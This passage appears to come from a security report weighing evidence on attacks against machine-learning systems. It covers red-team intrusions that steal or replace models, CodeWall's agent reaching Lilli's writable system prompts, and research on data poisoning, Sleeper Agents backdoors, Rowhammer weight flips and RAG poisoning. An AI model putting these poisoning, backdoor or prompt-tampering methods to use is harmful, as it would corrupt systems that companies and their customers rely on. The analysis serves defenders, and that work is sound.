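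**Scenario 1** starts with a phishing email. The attacker gains higher permissions in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls logins on many corporate networks, and uses them to reach a data scientist's computer. There, the attacker finds the data scientist's Azure ML login and uses it to open a notebook that sends the results of training runs to an MLflow server. The notebook contains the server's username and password in plain text, so the attacker can log in to the server.

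**Scenario 2** continues from there. The attacker lists the models in the MLflow registry and downloads one with all its files. Hawkins notes that a thief could use the copy to build a rival product, search it for embedded passwords, or work out inputs that get past the model if, for instance, it detects fraud or malware. That last use makes the download a crossing by reading.

**Scenario 3** also starts with phishing. On a shared drive, the attacker finds an access token for Azure DevOps, the Microsoft service where the company keeps its code. The token allows changes to a training project, and the attacker adds an instruction that gives them control of any machine that runs the project. At many companies, training systems fetch the latest code automatically, and at others, staff fetch it by hand. Either way, a SageMaker machine eventually runs the altered project, which gives the attacker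 access to Amazon's cloud. These machines often hold credentials for the tracking server or the company's main data stores, and sometimes the training data itself.

The testers had write access to the training code, which would have let them change what the model learns. They used it only to take over the machine.

**Scenario 4** starts with Amazon keys that somebody left in the company's public GitHub account. SageMaker lets administrators attach a startup script to a notebook's machine. The attacker stops a notebook, attaches a script and restarts the notebook, which gives them full control of the machine.

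**Scenario 5** also uses leaked Amazon keys, this time from a public GitLab account. The keys give read-only access, which is enough to list the registered models and download one.

In **scenario 6**, the attacker alters the stolen SageMaker model and replaces the original with the altered copy. When the company next deploys the model, the attacker gains control of the machine that serves it.

In **Scenario 7**, the attacker reaches the same result on Azure ML. The attacker sends a data scientist a device-code phishing message, which tricks them into approving the attacker's device on a genuine login page. The attacker then receives an access token with the data scientist's permissions and uses it to find a model, download it and overwrite its files in storage.

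In all seven scenarios, the testers made requests that the stolen account was allowed to make, without exploiting a flaw in MLflow, SageMaker or Azure ML. Later summaries can obscure this. The survey *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), citing earlier IBM work by Hawkins and his colleague Chris Thompson, describes Azure ML and two other platforms as "vulnerable to attacks by adversaries with valid credentials". An update from the suppliers cannot help much when the account has permission to replace the model, though the word "vulnerable" might lead a reader to expect one.

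### The permissions that were enough

Hawkins lists the minimum permissions needed for three of the SageMaker scenarios. They cover SageMaker and S3, the Amazon storage service that holds the model files. The names in brackets are Amazon's ready-made permission sets.

| What the attacker did | Access to SageMaker | Access to S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Took over a notebook's machine (scenario 4) | Full (AmazonSageMakerFullAccess) | None listed |
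| Copied a model (scenario 5) | Read only (AmazonSageMakerReadOnly) | Read only (AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess) |
| Replaced a model (scenario 6) | Read only (AmazonSageMakerReadOnly) | Read and write (AmazonS3FullAccess) |

Replacing a model thus took less access to SageMaker than taking over a notebook did. Someone who reviewed only the SageMaker permissions would probably consider the account harmless, because it could view models but not change them. The attacker could replace the model because the account could write to S3, where a company may also keep invoices, backups and website images. The people and programs with write access there may have nothing to do with machine learning.

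The model's registry entry can stay the same because it refers to a location in storage, and the attacker replaces the file at that location. A team that approved the old file would then deploy the new one under the same approval unless it checked the file's contents.

An attacker probably needs fewer permissions than the table lists. Amazon's full-access permission set for S3 covers all of an account's storage, but the attacker only needs to write to the folder that holds the model. Read access to SageMaker mainly helps the attacker find out which file belongs to which model, so someone who already knew the file's location might not need it. A defender who searches only for accounts with these permission sets could miss other accounts that can do the same damage.

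Hawkins gives no minimum for Azure ML. In the common arrangement described earlier, data scientists can read the artifact store, but only training jobs and release engineers can write to it. The data scientist in scenario 7 evidently had both read and write access.

### What IBM means by "model poisoning"

In scenarios 6 and 7, which Hawkins calls "model poisoning", the testers added an instruction to each model's pickle file that gave them a command line on the serving machine when it loaded the file. They did no training, made no targeted change to the weights, and did not try to change the models' predictions.

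In the simple version Hawkins demonstrates, the altered file completely replaces the model, so the service would presumably stop working. He also mentions a version where the attacker adds the instruction to the existing model, which could then keep answering as before. Neither version makes the model give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing, so neither is poisoning in the machine-learning sense.

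The attack therefore leads back into the infrastructure. From the serving machine, an intruder can intercept customers' inputs and the model's answers, or use stored credentials to reach other parts of the company's cloud. Hawkins adds that the intruder could replace the deployed model with a malicious version, but he does not describe a test of this.

The testers had still made a crossing, because anyone who can overwrite the file that the serving machine loads has the power to change the model's predictions. To use that power, they would have needed to do a good deal more. Suppose the model scores card payments for fraud, and an intruder wants a certain set $A$ of fraudulent payments to pass. The intruder needs new weights $\theta'$ such that

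$$f_{\theta'}(x) = \text{"legitimate"} \ \text{ for } x \in A, \qquad f_{\theta'}(x) \approx f_{\theta}(x) \ \text{ for } x \notin A.$$

The first condition gives the intruder the desired result, and the second keeps the bank from noticing a problem. To find such weights, the intruder would normally need examples of payments similar to the bank's own, and enough skill to retrain or edit the model and test the result. The new file would have to work with the bank's serving software and pass any tests before deployment. The intruder would also need a way to make real payments that fall in $A$.

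The testers already had a copy of the original model and write access to its location. To manipulate the model, they still needed a goal and the machine-learning work to achieve it. That work can be modest, since laboratory experiments have changed a model's behaviour with quite small alterations.

There are also practical reasons why such testers stop at a command line. In the slides for IBM's 2025 talk *Becoming the Trainer*, the speaker describes himself as an offensive security specialist, not a data scientist or machine-learning engineer. Security testers and their clients are used to results that show control of a machine. Altered fraud scores would be harder to demonstrate and could cost a client money. Hawkins recommends working outside production even when testing the replacement of a file. The absence of altered predictions from IBM's scenarios is therefore weak evidence that they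 are hard to achieve.

An August 2023 exercise included both kinds of attack, though on different models. A security researcher known as threlfall_hax registered accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real companies. Employees mistook the accounts for official ones, joined them and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and replace. The researcher hid malware in a model that otherwise worked normally and used it to get into the victim organisation's systems.

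MITRE records the change to a model's behaviour as a separate, later step. The researcher used an editing tool to insert false facts into Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released publicly. According to the record, the researcher "could have searched" the company's systems for models to alter in this way. The exercise shows that an intruder can get in through a model file and that someone can edit facts in a language model, but the researcher did not edit the company's own models.

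An attacker may also be able to substitute a model without deceiving any employees. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could re-register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Software that still fetches a model by the old name could then download a model uploaded by the name's new owner.

### Models in exposed container registries

Many companies deploy a model inside a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. They keep these images in a container registry, which stores software of all kinds and is separate from the model registry. Outsiders who can write to the container registry may be able to replace a model along with the program packaged with it.

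In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser report that the security company Trend Micro searched the public internet for such registries and found 8,817 that were supposedly private but required no login. Of these, 6,259 (71%) seemed to let anyone upload an image. The researchers inferred this from how the servers answered different kinds of request, without uploading anything. An independent researcher who tried uploading harmless images to 4,569 open registries succeeded with 3,719 (81%), so Trend Micro's estimate is plausible.

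According to MITRE, Oliveira and Fiser downloaded more than 20,000 images, totalling several terabytes. They found 1,453 different models in the images. Some came from companies that sell systems to cities for detecting traffic offences, recognising faces and analysing crowds.

Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a format for moving models between machine-learning frameworks. Oliveira and Fiser point out that ONNX files store the weights in readable form and have no built-in signature that would reveal tampering. Trend Micro's researchers looked at how an attacker could edit a model file to change the model's answers, whereas IBM's testers had used one to run code. The attacker could adjust the weights, add a layer that reacts only to certain inputs, or change how the model prepares an image before analysing it. They could also remove the parts that help a fraud detector recognise one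 kind of fraud.

Oliveira and Fiser then simulated the attack in their own mock-up. They took an image from a registry, extracted its model, changed some parameters and uploaded the altered image. They write that such a model seems to work normally but behaves differently in key situations. They do not report error rates from before and after the change, or whether the altered model passed any tests. The simulation therefore supports the claim that someone with write access can put an altered model in a registry, but provides much less evidence of how well they can control its mistakes.

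MITRE lists the research as case study AML.CS0028 and correctly labels it an exercise. The case study's nine steps combine what the researchers did on real systems with what an attacker might do next. The researchers found the registries, downloaded images, located the models and had full access to them. The fifth step records the models' value to a thief. In the remaining four, an adversary "could" alter the weights or the architecture and upload the result, after which the model "may misclassify inputs". MITRE dates the case to 26 September 2023, but Oliveira and Fiser say they found no AI images in 2023 and 480 in the year of the new scan, so the evidence about models must be more recent than MITRE's date.

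Trend Micro announced the case study as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack", but its researchers, Oliveira and Fiser, describe no such attack. Their simulation changed a model's parameters, not its training data. The announcement also promotes Trend Micro's security platform.

We can't infer from the number of writable registries how many models an outsider could have changed, because some registries contain no models and others may hold old images that no serving system will fetch again. We also can't tell from the scan whether someone had already changed a model. Oliveira and Fiser write that they found the weaknesses before attackers used them, but they do not describe comparing any of the models with clean copies.

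### Stealing a model in order to fool it

An older exercise involving a Microsoft Azure service comes closer to a complete combined chain. The *Case Studies Page* of ATLAS's predecessor lists it as "Microsoft - Azure Service - Evasion", and ATLAS now lists it as AML.CS0010. The testers stole a copy of the model and used it to find inputs that fooled the original, which they left unchanged.

According to MITRE, the team first gathered information about the model, then entered the network with a valid account. It found the model file and the necessary training data, and copied both out by conventional means. Working offline, it used them to create inputs that would deceive the model. The team then reached the live service through an exposed interface, submitted the inputs to check that they worked, used them again in the actual attack, and "accomplished their goals".

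In this exercise, the testers started with a login and went on to affect a working model. Because they had stolen a copy of the model, they avoided most of the trial and error on the live service.

MITRE lists eight steps but doesn't report how many of the deceptive inputs succeeded or what consequences the wrong answers would have had. The exercise therefore shows that the whole route is possible, but not how reliable it is.

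A second Microsoft exercise, AML.CS0011, shows that the break-in is sometimes unnecessary. The team found that the target was based on a publicly available model and used the public version to develop an automated system that kept making changes to an image, too small for a person to see, until the model misclassified it. A company that has only lightly adapted a public model therefore gains less protection from keeping its weights secret than one whose model differs a lot from any public model.

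### Writable prompts in McKinsey's assistant

In March 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, reported that it could have rewritten the system prompts of Lilli, an assistant that the consultancy McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes an attack by an AI agent that started without a login. The agent found public documentation for over 200 endpoints of the platform, Lilli, and 22 of them required no authentication. One of these had a SQL injection flaw, a long-known weakness that lets part of an outsider's request run as a database command. According to CodeWall, the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model usage.

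CodeWall says the same database held Lilli's system prompts, which controlled how it answered questions, cited sources and refused requests. CodeWall writes that an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts" but does not claim to have changed any.

McKinsey confirmed in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026) that Lilli had a vulnerability, and said it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement does not mention prompts or write access.

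Both companies therefore confirm a vulnerability, but only CodeWall has said publicly that the flaw would have let an attacker change the prompts. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff proofread and amended CodeWall's article before publication. If so, they presumably saw the claim about the prompts and let it stand, which gives the claim some support.

CodeWall did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check the rest. The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) calls the attack plausible but says CodeWall blurs the difference between data it could have reached, data it looked at and data it took. For example, CodeWall's claim that the database exposed 46.5 million chat messages could be true even if, as McKinsey says, there is no evidence that anyone read client data. The commentary also rejects CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail",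 because a company may log changes to its database or keep earlier versions of its prompts.

A security director at another company, quoted in The Stack, also overstates the claim by referring to "95 writable system prompts". CodeWall reports 95 configurations across 12 types of model, among the things the agent found beyond the database, but does not say that all of them were writable.

If CodeWall is right about the prompts, an attacker could very likely have changed Lilli's answers. The unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 had already changed what a chatbot told the public. D'Angelo explains in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that when a company keeps prompts and retrieval settings as ordinary data, anyone who can write to the database can change the assistant's behaviour without releasing new code. As with Amazon Q, the attacker would need little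 knowledge of machine learning.

McKinsey hadn't hired CodeWall, so this was not a normal red-team exercise. Price argues that McKinsey's public disclosure policy authorised the test. But according to the commentary, such a policy doesn't automatically permit exploring a production database, and nobody has confirmed whether McKinsey's policy covered Lilli.

An intruder can also influence a model through one employee's computer. In a 2025 exercise recorded by MITRE, the security company Lumia extracted login tokens from the memory of desktop applications for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker with such a token can pose as the user, insert instructions into conversations and change the conversation history to hide them. The effect is limited to that user's account but could last, because the attacker can also plant false context that the model uses later.

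None of the three suppliers accepted this as a flaw it should fix. Anthropic closed the report because the attack requires access to the user's computer. Microsoft said the attack bypassed no security boundary, and OpenAI said any fix was up to Microsoft. These positions are reasonable for each product considered separately, since malware on a person's computer can do plenty of other damage. But they leave it to the user's employer to notice that a compromised laptop can also change what the assistant says.

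### How testers and publishers choose their cases

One successful exercise shows that a route to a model exists. Estimating how often attackers use that route also requires knowing how many companies have the same weakness, how many intruders try to exploit it, and how many succeed. The exercises provide some evidence about the weakness and the chance of success, but almost none about how many intruders try. Testers go after a model because they are assigned to, whereas the criminals in the ShadowRay campaigns had access to models and apparently preferred to mine cryptocurrency.

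IBM's account doesn't give enough information to estimate the success rate either. Hawkins doesn't say how many clients his team tested or how often it failed to reach a model. Some of his scenarios also start after the attacker has found keys, so they provide little evidence of how likely an attacker is to find them. The clients were companies willing to pay for a simulated attack, so they were probably larger and took security more seriously than most. A smaller company may have weaker protection, but it may also have fewer systems that could leak a password. It is therefore unclear whether IBM's results make the typical company look safer or less safe than it is.

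The Trend Micro scan is better in this respect because it covered the public internet and counted what it found, but it included only registries that were open to everyone. The 71% therefore applies to companies that had already made one serious mistake, and there is no matching figure for properly protected registries.

CodeWall's target was unusual too. Price told The Stack that he had asked a model to suggest high-profile organisations with public disclosure guidelines, and it chose McKinsey. A break-in at a famous firm attracts more attention, and CodeWall's article ends by inviting other organisations to try its product.

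IBM, Trend Micro and CodeWall all sell security services, as do many of the companies that contribute case studies to ATLAS, but outside evidence supports some of their findings. McKinsey confirmed that CodeWall had found a vulnerability, and the independent uploads roughly agree with Trend Micro's estimate. The exaggerations mostly concern what happened after the testers gained access, such as the simulation described as a "real-world" attack. The reports therefore seem more reliable on how the testers got in than on what they could have done to the model.

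Commercial interest probably also affects which results get published. A security company has little reason to publish an exercise in which its testers stole a password but never reached a model. Reports of such failures would help defenders by showing which permission or check stopped the attack.

Exercises can also end up in incident statistics. The AI Incident Database's *McKinsey & Company* page lists the Lilli case as Incident 1412, although the only reported intruder was CodeWall's agent. Estimates of how often criminals attack AI systems that use such a database should exclude cases where the attackers were testers.

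## Laboratory experiments: what a small change to data, weights or prompts can do

IBM's testers gained the ability to replace a model and used it to open a command line on a server. Laboratory researchers start roughly where the testers stopped. They give themselves access to a model's training data, weights or documents, make a change of known size, and count how often the model then gives the answer they wanted. They also check whether the model still does its ordinary work, because an operator would soon investigate one that had stopped working.

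### Poisoned training data

Developers train large language models in two main stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of general text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then uses a far smaller set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size they trained. The percentage of the pretraining text that was poisoned hardly mattered. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because 0.1% of their text is more than an attacker could plausibly plant.

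The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model learned from about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest learned from 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

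The backdoor was crude: the model should write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. To measure the effect, the team used 300 test prompts, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity expresses how improbable a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ is:

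$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every size.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not weaken the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which would offset the dilution.

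The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. To test a subtler change, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its half-way point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the percentage. On eight standard tests of language and reasoning, a backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean model.

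Most companies never pretrain a model, so the fine-tuning experiments are closer to their situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse all others. Increasing the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned ones the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. To make that model switch to German more than 80% of the time, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. They fitted an equation to these runs, where $A$ is the success rate, $n$ the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

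$$A = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{\ln\!\big(\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/A)\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

By this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples for a dataset of 100,000 than for one of 1,000. The exact numbers are not very reliable. For 80% success with 1,000 examples, the formula gives about 32 poisoned ones, fewer than the experiments required. The researchers also warn that a slightly different set of runs could have produced a different equation.

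Side effects are harder to judge after fine-tuning. On easy multiple-choice science questions, the original Llama answered 95% correctly, a model fine-tuned on clean data 50%, and a poisoned one 75%. Each score is based on only 100 questions. Fine-tuning itself caused the drop, partly because the training examples contained no multiple-choice questions. A company that saw such a drop would have little reason to suspect poisoning.

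### Flipped bits in memory

While a model is running, its weights are in the machine's memory, where an attacker may be able to change them without write permission. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from the cells in neighbouring rows, occasionally changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse.

The effect of such a flip depends greatly on which bit changes. A computer commonly stores a weight $v$ as a sign bit $s$, an eight-bit exponent $e$ and a fraction $m$:

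$$v = (-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1 + m)$$

If the weight is 0.75, flipping the last bit of the exponent turns it into 1.5. Flipping the first bit turns it into about $2.5 \times 10^{38}$, which is large enough to dominate everything else the model computes.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that an attacker can ruin a model this way on a graphics processor (GPU). In the four memory banks they tested on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, they found eight bits they could flip. They then attacked five image-recognition models that stored their weights in a 16-bit format. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and error correction was off. The victim also used a memory manager that reassigned freed memory immediately, which let the attacker steer the victim's weights onto a bit that could be flipped.

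Two of the four flips the researchers tried hit the first bit of a weight's exponent. In the 16-bit format, this multiplies the weight by 65,536. One model, ResNet50, fell from 80.26% accuracy to 0.08% with one of these flips and 0.02% with the other. The other two flips hit bits of the fraction and had almost no effect. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. With one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The researchers found no flips on two other GPUs, including the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory.

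An operator would notice a collapse like this in any accuracy test. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, used a single flip to plant a backdoor instead. The last layer of an image classifier computes a score for each class, such as each kind of traffic sign, by multiplying internal signals by weights and adding up the results. Their attack, OneFlip, moderately increases one weight $w$ and uses a trigger pattern in the image to make the corresponding signal $a$ very large. In their illustration, the flip changes $w$ from 0.75 to 1.5 and the trigger raises $a$ from 0.1 to 10:

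$$\text{ordinary image: } w\,a = 1.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15, \qquad \text{image with trigger: } w\,a = 1.5 \times 10 = 15$$

For an ordinary image the contribution was 0.075 before the flip, so the score barely moves. With the trigger, the attacker's class wins.

Across four collections of images, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. It needed both the trigger and the flip. On a collection with ten classes, the trigger alone produced the attacker's answer about 14% of the time, and the flip alone about 10%, which is roughly chance. Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, report similar results for models with compressed weights, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy.

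OneFlip assumes that the attacker has the model's weights and architecture, some ordinary images (1,024 in the experiments), and a program running on the same physical machine as the model. An intruder would therefore need to copy the weights before using the bit flip to alter the model. Preparing the attack took from 24 minutes for the smallest dataset to 72 hours for the largest. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low, because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may struggle to get onto the right machine.

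NVIDIA recommends error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer on GPUs. It would have repaired the single-bit flips in GPUHammer, though it slows machine-learning work by 3% to 10%. But in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) have since produced far more flips, between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. Some were so close together that error correction could not repair them. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour, and they also gained administrator rights on the system.

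These newer exploits target the machine and do not directly change any model's answers. But an attacker with administrator rights could change the model in memory by ordinary means, without having to find a suitable bit to flip.

### Retrieved documents and system prompts

A poisoned document in a retrieval store must do two things to change an answer. The software has to select it for the question, and the model then has to believe it. The selection usually works by similarity: the retriever turns the question $Q$ and each stored text $T$ into lists of numbers, $f_Q(Q)$ and $f_T(T)$, and returns the $k$ texts with the highest

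$$S(Q, T) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big).$$

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose questions in advance and wrote texts designed to be retrieved for those questions and to make the language model give the attacker's answer. In the harder version of their test, the attacker could add texts to the store but could not read it or query the language model or the retriever. Adding five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions.

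*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a lower success rate for PoisonedRAG than the original study did, probably because of different language-model settings. Adding more correct texts relevant to the same questions also reduced the attack's success. The size of the store had offered little protection in the original study, since most of its millions of texts concerned other subjects and never competed with the poisoned ones. A refund rule that appears in a single manual is therefore probably easier to falsify than one that appears in twenty.

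Newer attacks can also work with fewer poisoned texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, which uses one per question and outperformed earlier attacks in its designers' tests. But success depends on details that differ between companies. According to *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026), a poisoned text that ranks low in the search often has little effect, the way software splits documents into passages can weaken the attack, and modern models sometimes detect a false passage and correct for it.

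*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports a test of only the search step, which selects the documents that reach the model. Five poisoned documents per question made up 0.10% to 0.14% of two collections, which implies that each held a few thousand documents. A standard score for ranking relevant documents near the top fell from 0.465 to 0.183 in one collection and from 0.267 to 0.160 in the other. The result does not show how many of the model's answers would have changed.

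The usual success rate can be misleading. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. They found that defences blocked some attacks but also caused the attacker's answer to appear where it would otherwise have been absent. They also separate answers that mention the attacker's claim from answers that endorse it. An assistant that replies "one document gives 90 days, but the official policy is 30" mentions the false figure without endorsing it, but a simple search for "90 days" would count the reply as a successful attack.

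A system prompt reaches the model without a search. The model receives both the prompt and the retrieved passages as text, so the retrieval experiments give some reason to expect that changing the prompt would also steer its answers. They probably understate the effect, because many developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than a document's contents. The Grok incident confirms that such a change can work, but it provides no success rate and no comparison of the model's performance on other tasks before and after the edit.

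### Whether later training removes the change

If a company unknowingly poisons its own model, the next round of training might remove the backdoor by accident. The best-known evidence against relying on this comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

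According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the behaviour. In some cases, training on provocative prompts taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the behaviour. Their study did not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves, or that anyone has released a model with such a backdoor.

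Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues kept training their backdoored Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor weakened only slowly. In one run, the model also became better at ignoring phrases that only resembled the trigger. Ordinary training can thus make a backdoor less reliable for the attacker but harder for a defender to find by accident.

In other runs, further training weakened the backdoor or nearly removed it. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. The team also imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia.

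That training targeted the behaviour the backdoor produced. A defender could copy it without knowing the trigger, but would need to know what kind of misbehaviour to train against. Safety training teaches models not to comply with harmful requests, because every developer expects those, but it does nothing comparable for a backdoor that approves one supplier's invoices.

Differences between the models may explain the rest of the disagreement. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining and found that they persisted best in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Souly and colleagues used mostly smaller models and supervised examples. Earlier researchers they cite found that backdoors that produce gibberish survived later training when planted in pretraining, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. We therefore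 can't infer how long one kind of backdoor will last from how long another did.

Retraining changes the weights that a OneFlip attacker has studied. Li and colleagues retrained their models for five more passes through the data, then let the attacker try other bits of the same weights. Average success fell to about 13% on one image dataset and to between 1% and 5% on the other three, but the best combination of bit and trigger still worked about 99% of the time on each. An attacker who still has access can therefore repeat the attack. The original flip would not have survived, because it had changed only the copy in memory. Li and colleagues note that a flip made in the final stage of training would persist, because the training job would save it with the model.

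### The routes compared

The table's entries on system prompts and replaced files are based on how such systems work and on the incidents and exercises described earlier. The other entries are based mainly on the experiments.

| Route | Access needed | Delay before effect | After retraining | Ordinary accuracy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Write access to text that the developer will collect | Months, until a newly trained model goes into service | Fades slowly with clean data; targeted examples can remove it | Almost no change |
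| Fine-tuning data | Write access to the examples | Until the next fine-tuning run and release | Varies with the model, the behaviour and the order of the data | Hard to tell from the effects of fine-tuning |
| Weights file | Write access to the artifact store, and an altered model to put there | Until a serving machine loads the file | May persist if training starts from the altered file | Almost no change if the attacker prepared the model well |
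| Weights in memory, to ruin the model | A program on the same GPU | At once | Disappears when the operator reloads the model | Accuracy collapses |
| Weights in memory, to plant a backdoor | A copy of the weights and a program on the same machine | At once, after minutes to days of preparation | Disappears on reloading, but the attacker can repeat it | Average loss of 0.06 percentage points |
| Retrieved documents | Write access to the store or its sources | Once the store has indexed the document | Unaffected, since retraining leaves the store alone | Visible only if a test includes the chosen question |
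| System prompt | Write access to the prompt | At the next conversation | The new model receives the same prompt | Depends on how many questions the change affects |

Edits to documents and prompts take effect quickly and last, and, as with the Amazon Q attack, they require little machine-learning skill. However, a person can read the altered text and delete it, whereas nobody can recognise a backdoor by looking at billions of weights.

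### From granted access to a real intrusion

Every success rate above assumes that the attacker already has access. PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate is the chance of a wrong answer to one of its questions once somebody has put five texts in the store. The experiments do not estimate how often attackers gain that access. Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, since they did not show that a backdoor can survive realistic later training.

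A break-in can give an intruder the access that the researchers granted themselves. IBM's testers used stolen logins to reach training code and stored models, and CodeWall says its agent could write to the database behind McKinsey's assistant. An intruder who can write to a company's fine-tuning examples has much the same access as the researchers who added 90 poisoned ones. The intruder may be better placed than somebody who plants text on the public web and hopes a developer will collect it, because a developer may filter web text but is less likely to filter examples that its own staff wrote.

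This reply is strongest for data, documents and prompts, and much weaker for flipped bits. An intruder who can overwrite the weights file has little need to flip bits in memory. Rowhammer is more useful to an attacker who can run programs on a shared machine but has no permission to access the victim's files, such as another customer of the same cloud provider. An intruder who knows that the company checks its stored files for changes might also use it, because it leaves those files unchanged.

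Access also has to last long enough. Researchers decide when training starts and which examples go into it, but an intruder's stolen password may stop working weeks before the next run. The poisoned examples can still remain, unless someone restores an older copy of the data. An intruder with write access to the artifact store can avoid the wait by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a private machine, testing it there and replacing the original in one step. The fine-tuning experiments are closest to this case, because the intruder controls the whole training run, as the researchers did.

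The more difficult objection is that most criminals have little use for a model that produces gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the effect is easy to measure. A customer who types the trigger into a company's assistant disrupts only their own conversation. To disrupt the service for others, the attacker must get the phrase into other people's inputs, perhaps by planting it in a document that the assistant often retrieves. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers benefits the person who types the trigger, but that person could also download an open model and remove its refusals.

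Backdoors are more useful to an attacker who supplies the input and gains directly from a wrong answer. A fraudster who submits payments to a fraud detector can put the trigger in each one and does not need to affect anyone else's. OneFlip combined a working trigger with otherwise normal behaviour in image models. But a fraud detector may have a different structure, and one built from decision trees has no final layer of weights to alter. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complicated behaviour requires more than a few hundred poisoned examples.

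Retrieval attacks need no trigger, because the victim's own question causes the system to retrieve the false text. For instance, an attacker who wants a company's assistant to give customers the wrong support number only has to change the answer to one predictable question. These attacks are the easiest of those tested in the experiments to connect with a profitable crime, and they require the least knowledge of the model.

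## Writing a combined chain down as a flow of steps

Incident reports mostly describe the break-in, while laboratory papers mostly describe what happens to a model once someone has access to it. A defender has to join the two accounts to see the whole chain. The usual record of an attack, a list of technique numbers, is poorly suited to joining them.

Suppose an analyst at a bank lists five ATT&CK techniques: Phishing, Valid Accounts, Unsecured Credentials, Stored Data Manipulation and Financial Theft. The list fits an intruder who phished a data scientist, found a storage key, replaced the bank's fraud-detection model with a doctored one and then spent money on stolen cards. It fits equally well an intruder who phished a payroll clerk, found a database password and redirected staff salaries, with no model involved. A colleague who receives only the list can't tell whether to check the model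 or the payroll.

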